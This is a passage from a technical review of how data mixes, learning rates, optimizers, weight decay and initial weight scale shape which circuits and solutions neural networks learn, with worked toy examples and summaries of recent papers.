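| 1-Gen | From how often each state has occurred | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and a feedforward block converts the average into a prediction |
| 2-Gen | From what followed earlier occurrences of the current state | An induction head across both layers |
| 1-Mem | Identifies the chain from single states, then uses its stored probabilities | The same average, which two feedforward blocks combine with the current state |
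| 2-Mem | Identifies the chain from pairs, then uses its stored probabilities | The first layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the last feedforward block decodes the average |

To find these circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. They also tested the 2-Mem circuit by pasting the averaged pair code from a sequence from one chain into the network while it processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain, as it should if the code identifies the chain.

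Every network began with 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, it moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more chains, it switched abruptly to 2-Gen, and at intermediate numbers it later moved to 2-Mem. Gibson and colleagues estimate that beyond about 7,000 chains, networks never memorise, however long they train.

They explain the lower boundary as a race. The induction head takes about the same time to form for any number of chains above this boundary, but memorising takes longer when there are more chains. To show how the leader can shut out its rival, they describe the prediction as a weighted average of two circuits' predictions:

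p = ϑp₁ + (1 − ϑ)p₂

Training increases ϑ if the first circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the second does. The first circuit receives a gradient proportional to ϑ, and the second receives one proportional to 1 − ϑ. A circuit's early lead can therefore grow, even if the other circuit would have been better in the end.

The seed matters most when memorising and forming an induction head develop at similar speeds. At K = 94, Gibson and colleagues trained networks with 64 seeds on the same distribution of chains. Some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between. Two interventions support the explanation that the relative speed of the two processes affects which one prevails. Slowing the development of the induction head, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the number of chains at the boundary.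 Supplying the chain's identity to the last feedforward block, which speeds up memorising, increased that number about tenfold.

The upper boundary seems to come from limited capacity. Gibson and colleagues found that the time between the appearance of 2-Gen and the start of memorising grew roughly as

1 / (7,000 − K)²

By this formula, the delay is about four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000. In a simplified model of the 2-Mem circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the boundary about tenfold. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from four seeds, and it is hard to confirm because a network that hasn't memorised its chains might still do so with more training. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains that networks memorised, gives about 5,000.

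A network can generalise without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues also forced the second attention layer to weight all positions equally, which rules out an induction head. A sufficiently wide network trained on enough chains still generalised, by using the averaged pair codes to represent the transition statistics themselves. Data diversity influenced whether the network generalised, and the architecture limited which circuit it could use.

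### Why in-context learning can disappear

Two papers from 2025 give different explanations for why a network that has learned to generalise from its prompt may later stop doing so. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and then a new image of one of them, and the network had to predict its label. Each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorise it.

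To distinguish the strategies, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. A network using in-context learning then gives the swapped label, while one using in-weights learning gives the original. The network's answers followed the swapped labels at first, but this behaviour later faded.

In-context learning gave way to a hybrid strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning. The network uses a stored association to pick the correct label from the two in the prompt, regardless of which character it appears beside. If the correct label is missing, the network does little better than guessing. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted towards the hybrid.

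Both strategies use the same second attention layer, which selects a label and copies it to the output. The transition happened in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by inserting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints. In checkpoints saved after the second layer had formed, the swap hardly changed the model's behaviour.

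Because of this overlap, the hybrid can help in-context learning develop. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, training stalled for a long time. When they gave the network the finished second layer from an ordinary run, it learned quickly. Second layers from a network trained only on prompts that require the hybrid also worked, if they were taken after that network had trained on between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. But if the hybrid had fully formed before the network saw prompts that allow both strategies, in-context learning never appeared.

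They reproduced the rise and fall with a small mathematical model:

L = (L_context + μ) · L_hybrid + κ‖a‖²‖d‖²

The loss L_context depends on the vectors a, b and c, while L_hybrid depends on d, b and c. The vectors b and c represent the second layer, and a and d represent the competing uses of the first. In the simulations, a had 20 entries and d had 160, so the model learned a sooner. The κ term penalises keeping both a and d. If μ is positive, only the hybrid can bring the total loss to 0, so it eventually replaces in-context learning. If μ is 0, in-context learning can also reach 0, and it remains because it formed first.

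Based on the model, Singh and colleagues expected in-context learning to persist if the training data made it as accurate as the hybrid. They therefore made the labelled image in the prompt identical to the one the network had to identify, which made copying easier without removing the fixed labels. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

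Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They compare a memorising strategy, which assumes that a prompt comes from one of the D training tasks, with a generalising one, which allows for any task from the wider distribution. After N training steps, their model gives the log of the odds in favour of memorising as

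η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − ΔC(D)

ΔL is the extra training loss of the generalising strategy. ΔC is the extra complexity of the memorising strategy, estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each strategy. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence from training accumulates, and a third, β, sets how strongly complexity counts.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. Memorising has the lower loss, and its advantage grows with N. The two strategies are equally likely after

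N* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

steps. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC would quadruple this time. More tasks increase the cost of memorising, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time to the transition grows faster than the number of tasks.

The model predicts a network's outputs by blending the two strategies in proportion to their probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on three tasks: estimating the contents of an urn, linear regression and classification. With only three fitted constants for each set of 11 training runs, the model closely matched the networks' predictions, including under conditions left out of the fit. The probability of memorising correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the networks' outputs were to that strategy's.

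The two explanations disagree about whether one strategy can help another develop. If networks only traded loss against complexity, prompts that only in-context learning can solve should make in-context learning easier to learn. Singh and colleagues found that they made it harder. The rational model applies only after both strategies have become serious candidates, so this result doesn't refute it, but the model doesn't explain the early delay. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that the model uses the complexity of a computer program, which may differ from how hard the strategy is to implement in a transformer.

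The rational model also gives one prediction for each combination of N and D, so it can't represent the two groups of seeds in the Markov experiment at K = 94. Its gradual blend may suit the urn task because that task needs only single counts and doesn't require an induction head to form suddenly.

The accounts also differ on very diverse data. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks move slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. In their model, generalisation can last indefinitely if the two strategies come to give nearly the same outputs. Gibson and colleagues attribute lasting generalisation to a limit on how many chains the network can store. Training decoders of different sizes for much longer, with chain counts above and below the estimated limit, could help separate these explanations.

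### Mixing facts into web text

Language-model developers usually combine large amounts of web text with small, information-rich datasets. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) examines how much a model learns from the smaller dataset. Gu, Lyu and colleagues invented 320,000 people, wrote biographies with details such as birth city and employer, and mixed these with web text. After training, they prompted models with phrases such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and counted exact answers.

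In models with 70 million weights, accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 10 to 25 per cent of the data, and improved steadily once they exceeded 30 per cent. In models with 410 million weights and four times as many biographies, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30 per cent of the data or less, and reached 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent. When the share of biographies was fixed, accuracy also rose suddenly above a certain model size. Similar thresholds in the mix appeared in models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and in a task that required calculating the slope between two points.

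Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With a 20 per cent share of biographies, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. When the share, r, was above 40 per cent, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy was roughly proportional to 1/r. At lower shares, it grew much faster as r fell.

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. Suppose the same amount of capacity can store either one of n biographies or some knowledge about web text. Storing the biography reduces the loss by s on the text about that person, and storing the web knowledge reduces the average loss on web text by w. The biography is worth storing if

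r · s/n > (1 − r) · w

All biographies appear equally often, so they all become worth storing at about the same threshold value of r. Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, which makes w smaller and lowers the threshold. Gu and colleagues derived a power law relating the threshold to model size, and tests on biographies and on Wikipedia facts supported it.

The formula also suggests using a random subset of the biographies as a remedy, since this reduces n and makes each remaining biography appear more often. Gu and colleagues found that this helped models memorise significantly more biographies in total, as did adding shorter rewordings of the facts.

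These experiments show that the data mix can determine whether a language model learns something, but they don't identify the model's circuits or compare two rules that fit the same examples. They also suggest that results from a small model may not predict how a larger one will respond to the same mix, since the same share of biographies can be below the small model's threshold and above the large one's.

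### Sharp and gradual changes

In these experiments, the data mix changes how fast a network learns each solution or how much capacity the solution takes up. When two circuits need about the same time to form, the seed can determine which forms first, but small differences in the starting weights are unlikely to reverse the order when one forms well ahead of the other. The Markov study gives the strongest evidence for this kind of race between circuits, because changing the learning speeds moved the boundary. For the grammar networks, a race could explain why stable runs split between the two rules, but not why other runs keep switching between them long after the training loss has levelled off.

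Some changes in the mix have a more gradual effect. In another experiment by Qin and colleagues, networks changed past-tense sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with "zebra", and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "peacocks". When 5 per cent of the training sentences were center-embedded, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences. As the share rose towards 50 per cent, more seeds learned the hierarchical rule.

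Average accuracy can change gradually even when individual runs split sharply. If the share of runs that follow the hierarchical rule rises from 20 to 50 to 80 per cent, average accuracy rises with it, even if every run scores either 0 or 100 per cent. The networks trained on the tense task showed some of this pattern, with the most stable runs again closest to the extremes. With only a few seeds per mix, researchers could easily mistake this split for a smooth effect.

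Other transitions, such as the one from 1-Mem to 2-Mem, are gradual within a single network. Shared components may explain why. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, which can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. They varied two of the starting weights and recorded which circuit formed. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 had a sharp boundary with each of the others, because these circuits use the same layers in incompatible ways. The boundary between the other two was gradual, because both use the first layer to attend to the previous token.

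To win, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed a high starting value for a weight that belongs to the circuit in layers 2 and 3, so the winner wasn't simply the circuit with the largest starting weights. Musat and colleagues suggest that this weight strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which in turn holds back the one in layers 1 and 3.

1-Mem and 2-Mem also have much in common, since both identify a chain and then retrieve its stored probabilities. But a transition isn't always abrupt when two circuits use a component in incompatible ways. In the handwritten-character experiments, in-context learning and the hybrid used the first layer differently, yet the shift between them took millions of training sequences. Gibson and colleagues' explanation of the sharp boundary at 94 chains also depends on one circuit forming suddenly, as the induction head does, whereas the hybrid developed slowly.

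## How the learning rate and the optimizer change what is learned

The data mix can determine which of two circuits forms by changing how fast each develops. The learning rate can also change the order in which a network learns things, and a large one prevents gradient descent from settling at some solutions. The two-weight network, which outputs abx and has to return x, is small enough that we can work out why.

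### Solutions that are too sharp

With small steps, training from (a, b) = (3, 0.1) ends near (3.02, 0.33), because a² − b² keeps its starting value. To see what large steps do, write r for the error ab − 1. One step with learning rate η changes the weights to a − ηrb and b − ηra. Multiplying these and subtracting 1 gives the new error:

r_new = r · [1 − η(a² + b²) + η²r·ab]

Close to a solution r is tiny, so the last term hardly matters, and each step multiplies the error by about 1 − η(a² + b²). The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

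a² + b² < 2/η

At (3.02, 0.33), a² + b² is about 9.2. A learning rate of 0.1 allows any value below 20, so training can settle there. A rate of 0.3 allows only values below 6.7. Every step near (3.02, 0.33) would then multiply the error by about −1.8, so the network would overshoot the target by more each time. Training at this rate goes as follows:

| Step | a | b | ab | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
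| 0 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 9.01 |
| 1 | 3.02 | 0.73 | 2.21 | 9.66 |
| 2 | 2.76 | −0.36 | −1.00 | 7.73 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 1.29 | 3.28 | 8.12 |
| 4 | 1.66 | −0.45 | −0.74 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 1.48 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 2.53 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 2.70 |
| End | 1.51 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 2.71 |

The overshooting brings the two weights closer in size. Every step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r². For tiny η this factor is almost 1, which gives the conservation law for small steps. Here the large errors of the first five steps reduce a² − b² from 8.99 to 1.85, after which it hardly changes. The most balanced solutions, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have a² + b² = 2, the smallest possible value, so no solution is stable at learning rates above 1.

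At a solution of this network, a² + b² is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix. The limit of 2/η also applies to gradient descent on larger networks. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that when networks are trained on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, a state they called the edge of stability. It is less certain whether language models do the same. They are trained on random batches with optimizers that adapt to the curvature, and Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, describe the evidence as consistent with the idea but not definitive.

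In the two-weight network, the sharpness is 10,000 at weights (100, 0.01) but only 2 at (1, 1), although both pairs compute the same function. The learning rate therefore only affects which rescaled version of that function the network learns. It can change the function only where sharpness depends on what the network computes.

### When a flat solution is a simple one

Researchers have established such a link for networks with a single input. In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) trained networks with 400 ReLU neurons to classify 80, 160 or 400 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. They drew each label at random, with the probability of one class peaking at 0. Even at the peak, about 27 per cent of the labels belonged to the less likely class, so a network that fitted every label had learned noise.

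They measured the complexity of a learned function f by

∫ |f″(x)| dx

A ReLU network's output consists of straight segments, and its complexity here is the sum of the sizes of the changes in slope between them. The true function rises with slope 1 and then falls with slope −1, so its complexity is 2. A zigzag that switches ten times between slopes of 5 and −5 has a complexity of 100.

Learning rates of 0.8 or 1 led to simple functions, while a rate of 0.01 led to complicated ones that fit the noise. The error was lowest at rates in between. Qiao and Wang also plotted each neuron's contribution to the output and found that it looked very different from its contribution at the start of training, so the networks had learned new features instead of just reweighting random ones.

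The runs with small rates also reached a lower training loss, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of fitting the data more closely. One could separate them by stopping a small-rate run when its loss matches that of a large-rate run and comparing the two learned functions.

The theory also depends on the loss. An earlier paper by Qiao and colleagues proved that if such a network minimises the squared error, solutions below the sharpness limit cannot overfit. Qiao and Wang show that this fails for the logistic loss, which is standard in classification. The curvature of this loss for one example is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the label. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.00005 when the network's output is 10. A network can therefore reduce its sharpness by becoming more confident, without becoming simpler. Qiao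 and Wang prove that arbitrarily flat solutions can fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Their guarantee of smoothness covers only the regions where the right answer is uncertain, and they don't prove that gradient descent will reach a solution to which it applies.

### A patch that only the small learning rate picks up

Li, Wei and Ma (2020), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, explained the benefit of large learning rates by the order in which a network learns different patterns. Developers commonly start with a large rate and lower it later. A network trained this way can perform worse than one trained with a small rate until its rate drops, but it then performs better.

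The explanation starts from data with two kinds of pattern. One is simple but noisy. A straight boundary separates the two classes, but locating it takes many examples. The other is easy to memorise but needs a more complicated function, because it consists of three nearby points in a row, with the middle one in one class and the outer two in the other. Suppose that 20 per cent of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20 per cent only the memorisable one, and 60 per cent both.

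A network with a small learning rate memorises the three points quickly. The examples with both patterns then produce almost no loss, so the network learns the noisy pattern from only 20 per cent of the data. With a large rate, random noise in the updates keeps moving the places where the ReLUs switch on. The network can't memorise the three points unless some of these places stay between them, so it first learns the noisy pattern from 80 per cent of the data, and memorises the points once the rate drops. Li and colleagues prove this for a two-layer network, using Gaussian noise in place of the noise from random batches.

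They then tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs. They left 10,000 of the 50,000 training images clean. Each time one of the other 40,000 came up, they showed the network either the image with a small patch added in the centre (80 per cent of the time) or the patch alone (20 per cent). The patch was a fixed random pattern of 7 × 7 pixels, varied slightly for each class, so it was enough to identify the class. They trained WideResNets for 60 epochs. The large learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 after 30 epochs, while the small rate was 0.004 throughout.

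| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on the patched mix |
|---|---|---|
| Large rate, then small | 87.61% | 95.35% |
| Small rate | 69.89% | 92.83% |
| Small rate with added noise | 81.36% | 94.43% |

The network with the small rate learned the patch almost immediately, while the one with the large rate did not learn it until the rate dropped. Their scores on a test set made like the training data are within 3 percentage points of each other, so that test would barely have revealed the difference.

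Large learning rates also help on ordinary CIFAR-10, so Li and colleagues trained networks on images without patches for comparison. With all 50,000 clean images, the small-rate network reached 83 per cent accuracy and the large-rate network 90 per cent. With only 10,000 clean images, they reached 65 and 76 per cent. The patch therefore lowered the small-rate network's accuracy by about 13 points and the large-rate network's by about 2. This left the small-rate network close to its accuracy with 10,000 clean images, as though it had learned little from the photographs that carried a patch.

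The last row of the table suggests that noise is an important part of the mechanism. Li and colleagues kept the small rate but added random noise before each ReLU and reduced the noise after epoch 30, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, they tuned the patch so that networks trained at the two rates would differ in how they used it. If the patch had been easier or harder to learn, both networks might have relied on it, or both might have ignored it. The experiment shows that the learning rate can determine which of two sets of features a network learns, but not how often this happens with natural data.

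### Sparse features from large steps

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, studied the period when the learning rate is large and the training loss has stopped falling. They found that the network keeps changing during this period, with fewer and fewer of its neurons responding to any given input.

The loss stops falling because the steps are too large to settle but too small to diverge. If the loss were exactly quadratic, there would be only one such learning rate, 2 divided by the sharpness. Other losses allow a range of rates. Take a network with one weight that outputs θ²x and has to return x, where x is always 1. With the loss ¼(1 − θ²)², each step is

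θ ← θ + ηθ(1 − θ²)

For learning rates between 1 and about 1.2, θ jumps back and forth across the right value indefinitely. At η = 1.2, it ends up alternating between 0.73 and 1.14.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch at each step, adds noise to this bouncing. The noise is proportional to the remaining errors, so it persists as long as the loss stays high. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied this noise in a network that outputs Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ, where the noise in each of uᵢ and vᵢ is proportional to the other. Noise that multiplies a quantity tends to shrink it, just as a rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original. Fitting the data raises the useful weights again, while the others shrink towards zero. In an experiment with 80 examples and 200 inputs, of which only 20 mattered, longer periods of large steps produced sparser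 and more accurate networks. Gradient descent with large steps but without random batches did not generally find the sparsest solution.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sparsity in larger networks as the share of a layer's neurons that are active for an input, averaged over the training set. A lower share means sparser features. They counted neurons with a correlation of at least 0.95 as a single neuron. For example, if an input activates six of ten neurons and three of those six are near copies of one another, the three count as one, which leaves four active neurons and a share of 40 per cent.

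The networks were DenseNets, 100-layer image networks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. In the last block of layers, the share was typically 50 to 60 per cent with small steps and 10 to 20 per cent with large ones. In the basic setting on CIFAR-100, the test error was 60 per cent with small steps and 35 per cent with large ones.

These runs followed different schedules, and Andriushchenko and colleagues did not match them for training loss, so part of the difference may come from how closely each network fitted its data. In a smaller experiment that controls for this, they trained a network with ten neurons in each hidden layer to imitate one with two, using 50 examples. All runs reached a training loss of 0.001, but those that used large steps for longer had sparser features and a lower test loss. Whether sparsity causes the better accuracy on natural images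 is still open, as they acknowledge.

### A narrow band of useful rates

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) found in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* that only a narrow range of initial learning rates gives the best result. The results above therefore don't mean that a larger rate is always better, even below the point where training breaks down.

They first had to deal with a complication. Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the overall size of the weights. Doubling the weights then halves the gradient, and the same step also turns a vector twice as long. The step therefore has a quarter of its former effect. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, express this as an effective learning rate of

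η / ‖θ‖²

for gradient descent, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. For Adam it is about η / ‖θ‖. Because weights usually change in size during training, a constant learning rate doesn't give a constant effective rate. Sadrtdinov and colleagues therefore held the length of the weight vector fixed.

In one study, researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at many different constant learning rates. At low rates, training converged. At intermediate rates, the loss levelled off and fluctuated, and at high rates the networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then continued the runs at low rates. The best networks had started just above the threshold at which training stops converging. Whichever low rate followed, these networks were about equally good, lay close together and had no loss barrier between them. Runs that started at higher intermediate rates reached worse solutions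 that differed more from one another.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues built a task with 16 features, each sufficient to classify every example. They trained small networks on it with 50 random seeds, then tested which features the networks used by giving them examples in which only one feature was informative. At low learning rates, the networks used all 16 features about equally and none of them reliably. Just above the threshold, they relied strongly on a few. At higher rates, accuracy fell on all of the features. Which features a network preferred varied from run to run with the random choices made in training, even though all 16 were equally useful.

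The experiments on photographs used spatial frequencies as a stand-in for features. Low frequencies carry large areas of colour, and high ones carry fine detail. The networks were tested on images filtered to keep only one band of frequencies. Those trained with an initial learning rate just above the threshold were much more accurate on the middle band than on the others, while those trained with low rates showed no such difference.

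While the learning rate is still large, these networks have a higher training loss than those that have already converged, so comparing them at that stage is not quite fair. But the same preferences remained after the second stage, which used a low rate, so unequal training loss is unlikely to explain all of the effect.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured sparsity by counting the input features a network relies on, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues counted active neurons. A network could use many neurons to represent a few features, so the two measures need not peak at the same learning rate.

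Sadrtdinov and colleagues also question the idea that large learning rates favour simple patterns, since the middle frequencies are more complex than the background colour. Li and colleagues' own experiment doesn't fit that idea neatly either, because the photographs served as the simple pattern even though no straight boundary separates cats from dogs. Both experiments are compatible with the weaker claim that large learning rates delay the learning of patterns that require precisely set weights.

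The narrow band matters less in practice because a run that starts above it can still do well if the learning rate falls gradually through it, as it does in most practical schedules. The main findings also held for a conventionally trained ResNet-18, which reached about 95 per cent accuracy, and for vision transformers, although the boundaries were less clear. All this evidence comes from image classification and one artificial task.

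### Lazy and rich training

Researchers often describe these differences as lazy and rich training. In lazy training, a network fits its examples while its internal features stay almost as they were at the start. In rich training, it learns new features for the task. Suppose a network outputs α(ab − 1)x, starts at a = b = 1 and has to learn to return x. It needs ab = 1 + 1/α. If α is 1, both weights have to grow to 1.41, but if α is 100, they only have to reach 1.005, and over that distance the output is practically a linear function of the weights. Similarly, if tiny changes to many weights are enough for a large network to fit the data, training does little more than recombine the features that the random starting weights provide. Large starting weights, large output scales and small learning rates all make lazy training more likely. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the early and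 middle layers of their image networks stayed close to their random starting values when the steps were small.

Lyle and colleagues link this distinction to grokking. On this view, memorisation is lazy, and the network generalises later, when it reorganises its features. They trained transformers with a single attention block on a fifth of all sums modulo 117. Almost all the networks fitted their training examples within about 1,000 of the 1 million steps. Raising the effective learning rate could then trigger generalisation at any point, and the rates that did so also changed the features faster. Because training accuracy was already nearly perfect, a better fit to the training data can't explain much of the change.

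The lazy and rich categories are coarse. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, point out that networks can learn quite different features and still all count as rich, and that a change in features can be harmful. They varied the output scale, as in the example with α, and measured how easily the activations for different classes could be told apart. Their main measure, capacity, is higher when fewer dimensions of the activations are enough to separate the classes. They also distinguished several stages and strategies within rich training by tracking the size, dimension and alignment of each class's cloud of activations.

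### Which features survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts with features learned during long pre-training rather than random ones, so overwriting them discards something useful. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with about a billion weights each (two OLMo models, Hubble and Gemma 3) on conversations. After a warm-up, they held the learning rate constant, at a different value in different runs. They then gave the models six tests of general ability.

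All the models lost some of these abilities, but at any given training loss, those trained with higher learning rates had lost more. If the models were not matched on training loss, this difference might arise simply because the high-rate models had trained further.

They also measured how far the residual stream had moved away from the original model. For each model, they took the k directions along which its activations vary most, and stacked them as the rows of a matrix, Q_base for the original and Q_FT for the fine-tuned model. If σᵢ are the singular values of Q_base·Q_FTᵀ, the mean principal angle is

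MPA = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos σᵢ

The angle between the k-dimensional spaces that two models use is 0 if the spaces are the same and π/2 if they are at right angles. Higher learning rates gave larger angles, including when the models were compared at equal training loss. The features found by sparse autoencoders in Gemma 3 showed the same pattern. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another measure of similarity between representations, gave results too noisy to use.

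Rofin and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens within single steps. As a step gets longer, the angle grows roughly in proportion, but each further increase in length lowers the loss by less. Suppose a step of length s moves the features by s and lowers the loss by s − s²/4. One step of length 1 lowers the loss by 0.75. A step of length 0.1 lowers it by 0.0975, so the same reduction takes about 7.7 steps, which together move the features by only 0.77. Most of the difference between learning rates arose early in fine-tuning.

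One experiment tested which features disappear when a network of the form Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ learns a new task. Its pre-trained weights covered one group of inputs, and the new task required another group that partly overlapped with it. Training loss fell almost to zero with both large and small steps, but large steps largely erased the features that only pre-training had needed, while small steps kept more of them. There were fewer examples than weights, so the new task didn't require either outcome.

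The learning rate in pre-training may also matter. Developers usually lower it towards the end, which allows the model to move into sharper regions of the loss. In the toy network, time spent in sharper regions was correlated with more forgetting. Rofin and colleagues use this to explain why longer pre-training can make a model forget more during fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues sometimes found higher loss barriers when they fine-tuned later checkpoints. They attributed this to overfitting, but the move into sharper regions might also help explain it.

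### Optimizers that reach different solutions

An optimizer can change the direction of a step as well as its length. Many optimizers follow the rule

θ ← θ − ηP∇L(θ)

where P is a matrix called the preconditioner. In gradient descent, P changes nothing. In Adam it rescales each weight's step separately, according to the size of that weight's recent gradients.

Changing only the optimizer can change which solution a network learns. Suppose a network outputs pu + qv, v is always 3u in the training data, and the correct output is u. Any weights with p + 3q = 1 fit this data perfectly. Training starts at (p, q) = (0, 0). The gradient for q is always three times the gradient for p, so gradient descent moves q three times as far and ends at (0.1, 0.3). Adam divides out the difference in size and moves both weights equally, so it ends at (0.25, 0.25). Both networks have zero training loss, but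 on the input u = 1, v = 0, the first outputs 0.1 and the second outputs 0.25.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed. Speed is the right criterion for a convex loss with a single minimum, but a neural network has many minima, and different optimizers take different paths to them. They propose that developers design optimizers to produce particular properties, such as sparse features or resistance to forgetting. This would be especially useful for fine-tuning, when it is too late to change the architecture.

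One set of experiments tested Shampoo, an optimizer whose preconditioner accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. The researchers expected this to avoid unnecessary weight changes and so produce more compact representations. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three tasks in succession, each of which involved recognising handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a different fixed order. Networks trained with Shampoo remembered the earlier tasks better than those trained with SGD or AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. Their activations also varied along fewer directions, even though training started from the same weights with all three optimizers.

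In a related experiment, the network learned the ten digits two at a time. Performance on earlier pairs fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help. Networks trained with Adam also had more similar representations of different digits.

In the experiment with shuffled pixels, Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately and used the test error to decide when to stop training on each task. This is a fair way to compare performance, but the networks may have ended with different training losses and after different numbers of steps, which could explain some of the difference in their representations. The networks are also very small, and Pascanu and colleagues present these cases as closer to thought experiments than to a systematic study.

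### Weight decay and the size of the starting weights

Weight decay can erase differences that the starting weights would otherwise preserve. If one adds the penalty ½λ(a² + b²) to the loss of the two-weight network and takes small steps, the earlier calculation gives

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²)

so a² − b² decays exponentially instead of staying constant. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, it halves about every 3,500 steps. All runs that start with a positive sum a + b then end at the same point, where both weights equal √(1 − λ), or about 0.995. The price is a small error, since the network now multiplies its input by 0.99. The same tendency might help explain why Bali and colleagues found attention heads to be more similar across seeds when training included weight decay.

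Smaller starting weights can also reduce the influence of the seed. In the network that outputs pu + qv with u always equal to v, training from (p, q) = (0.8, 0) ended at (0.9, 0.1), while training from (0.08, 0) ends at (0.54, 0.46). Swapping the starting values of p and q changes the output on u = 1, v = 0 by 0.08 with the smaller weights, compared with 0.8 with the larger ones.

In transformers, both settings can affect whether a network learns a rule or memorises. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used sequences of numbers that contained two symbols in a row. Each of the four symbols stood for an operation:

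| Symbol | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | add 5 | add 1 | subtract 2 | subtract 8 |

The network had to apply both operations to the number just before them. For example, "23 a b" gives 23 + 5 + 1 = 29. Zhang and colleagues trained on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of the four symbols and kept "c d" and "d c" for the out-of-distribution test. A network can subtract 10 for both held-out pairs if it has learned what each symbol does, but not if it has only stored the effect of each training pair as a unit.

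They drew the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation

1 / n^γ

where n is the number of inputs to the layer. For n = 100, γ = 0.5 gives 0.1 and γ = 1 gives 0.01. With weight decay held at a low value, they found three kinds of outcome in a GPT-2 model as the starting weights became smaller:

| Starting weights | New examples of trained pairs | Untrained pairs | What the network had learned |
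|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Poor | Poor | Mostly individual examples |
| Medium | Good | Poor | The effect of each pair as a unit |
| Small | Good | Good | The effect of each symbol |

In the middle range, networks with smaller starting weights usually gave the same answer for "c d" and "d c", even though they got the untrained pairs wrong. They had apparently learned that order doesn't matter without learning what the symbols do. An ordinary test set would not have distinguished the networks in the last two rows of the table, since both kinds did well on new examples of the trained pairs.

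Stronger weight decay also favoured the solution based on single symbols. Zhang and colleagues attribute both effects to a preference for low complexity. In the networks that learned the symbols, the weights of many neurons pointed in a few shared directions, so each network behaved like a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues report similar benefits for image generation and natural-language tasks. The networks often needed much smaller starting weights than the usual defaults to perform well on the untrained pairs.

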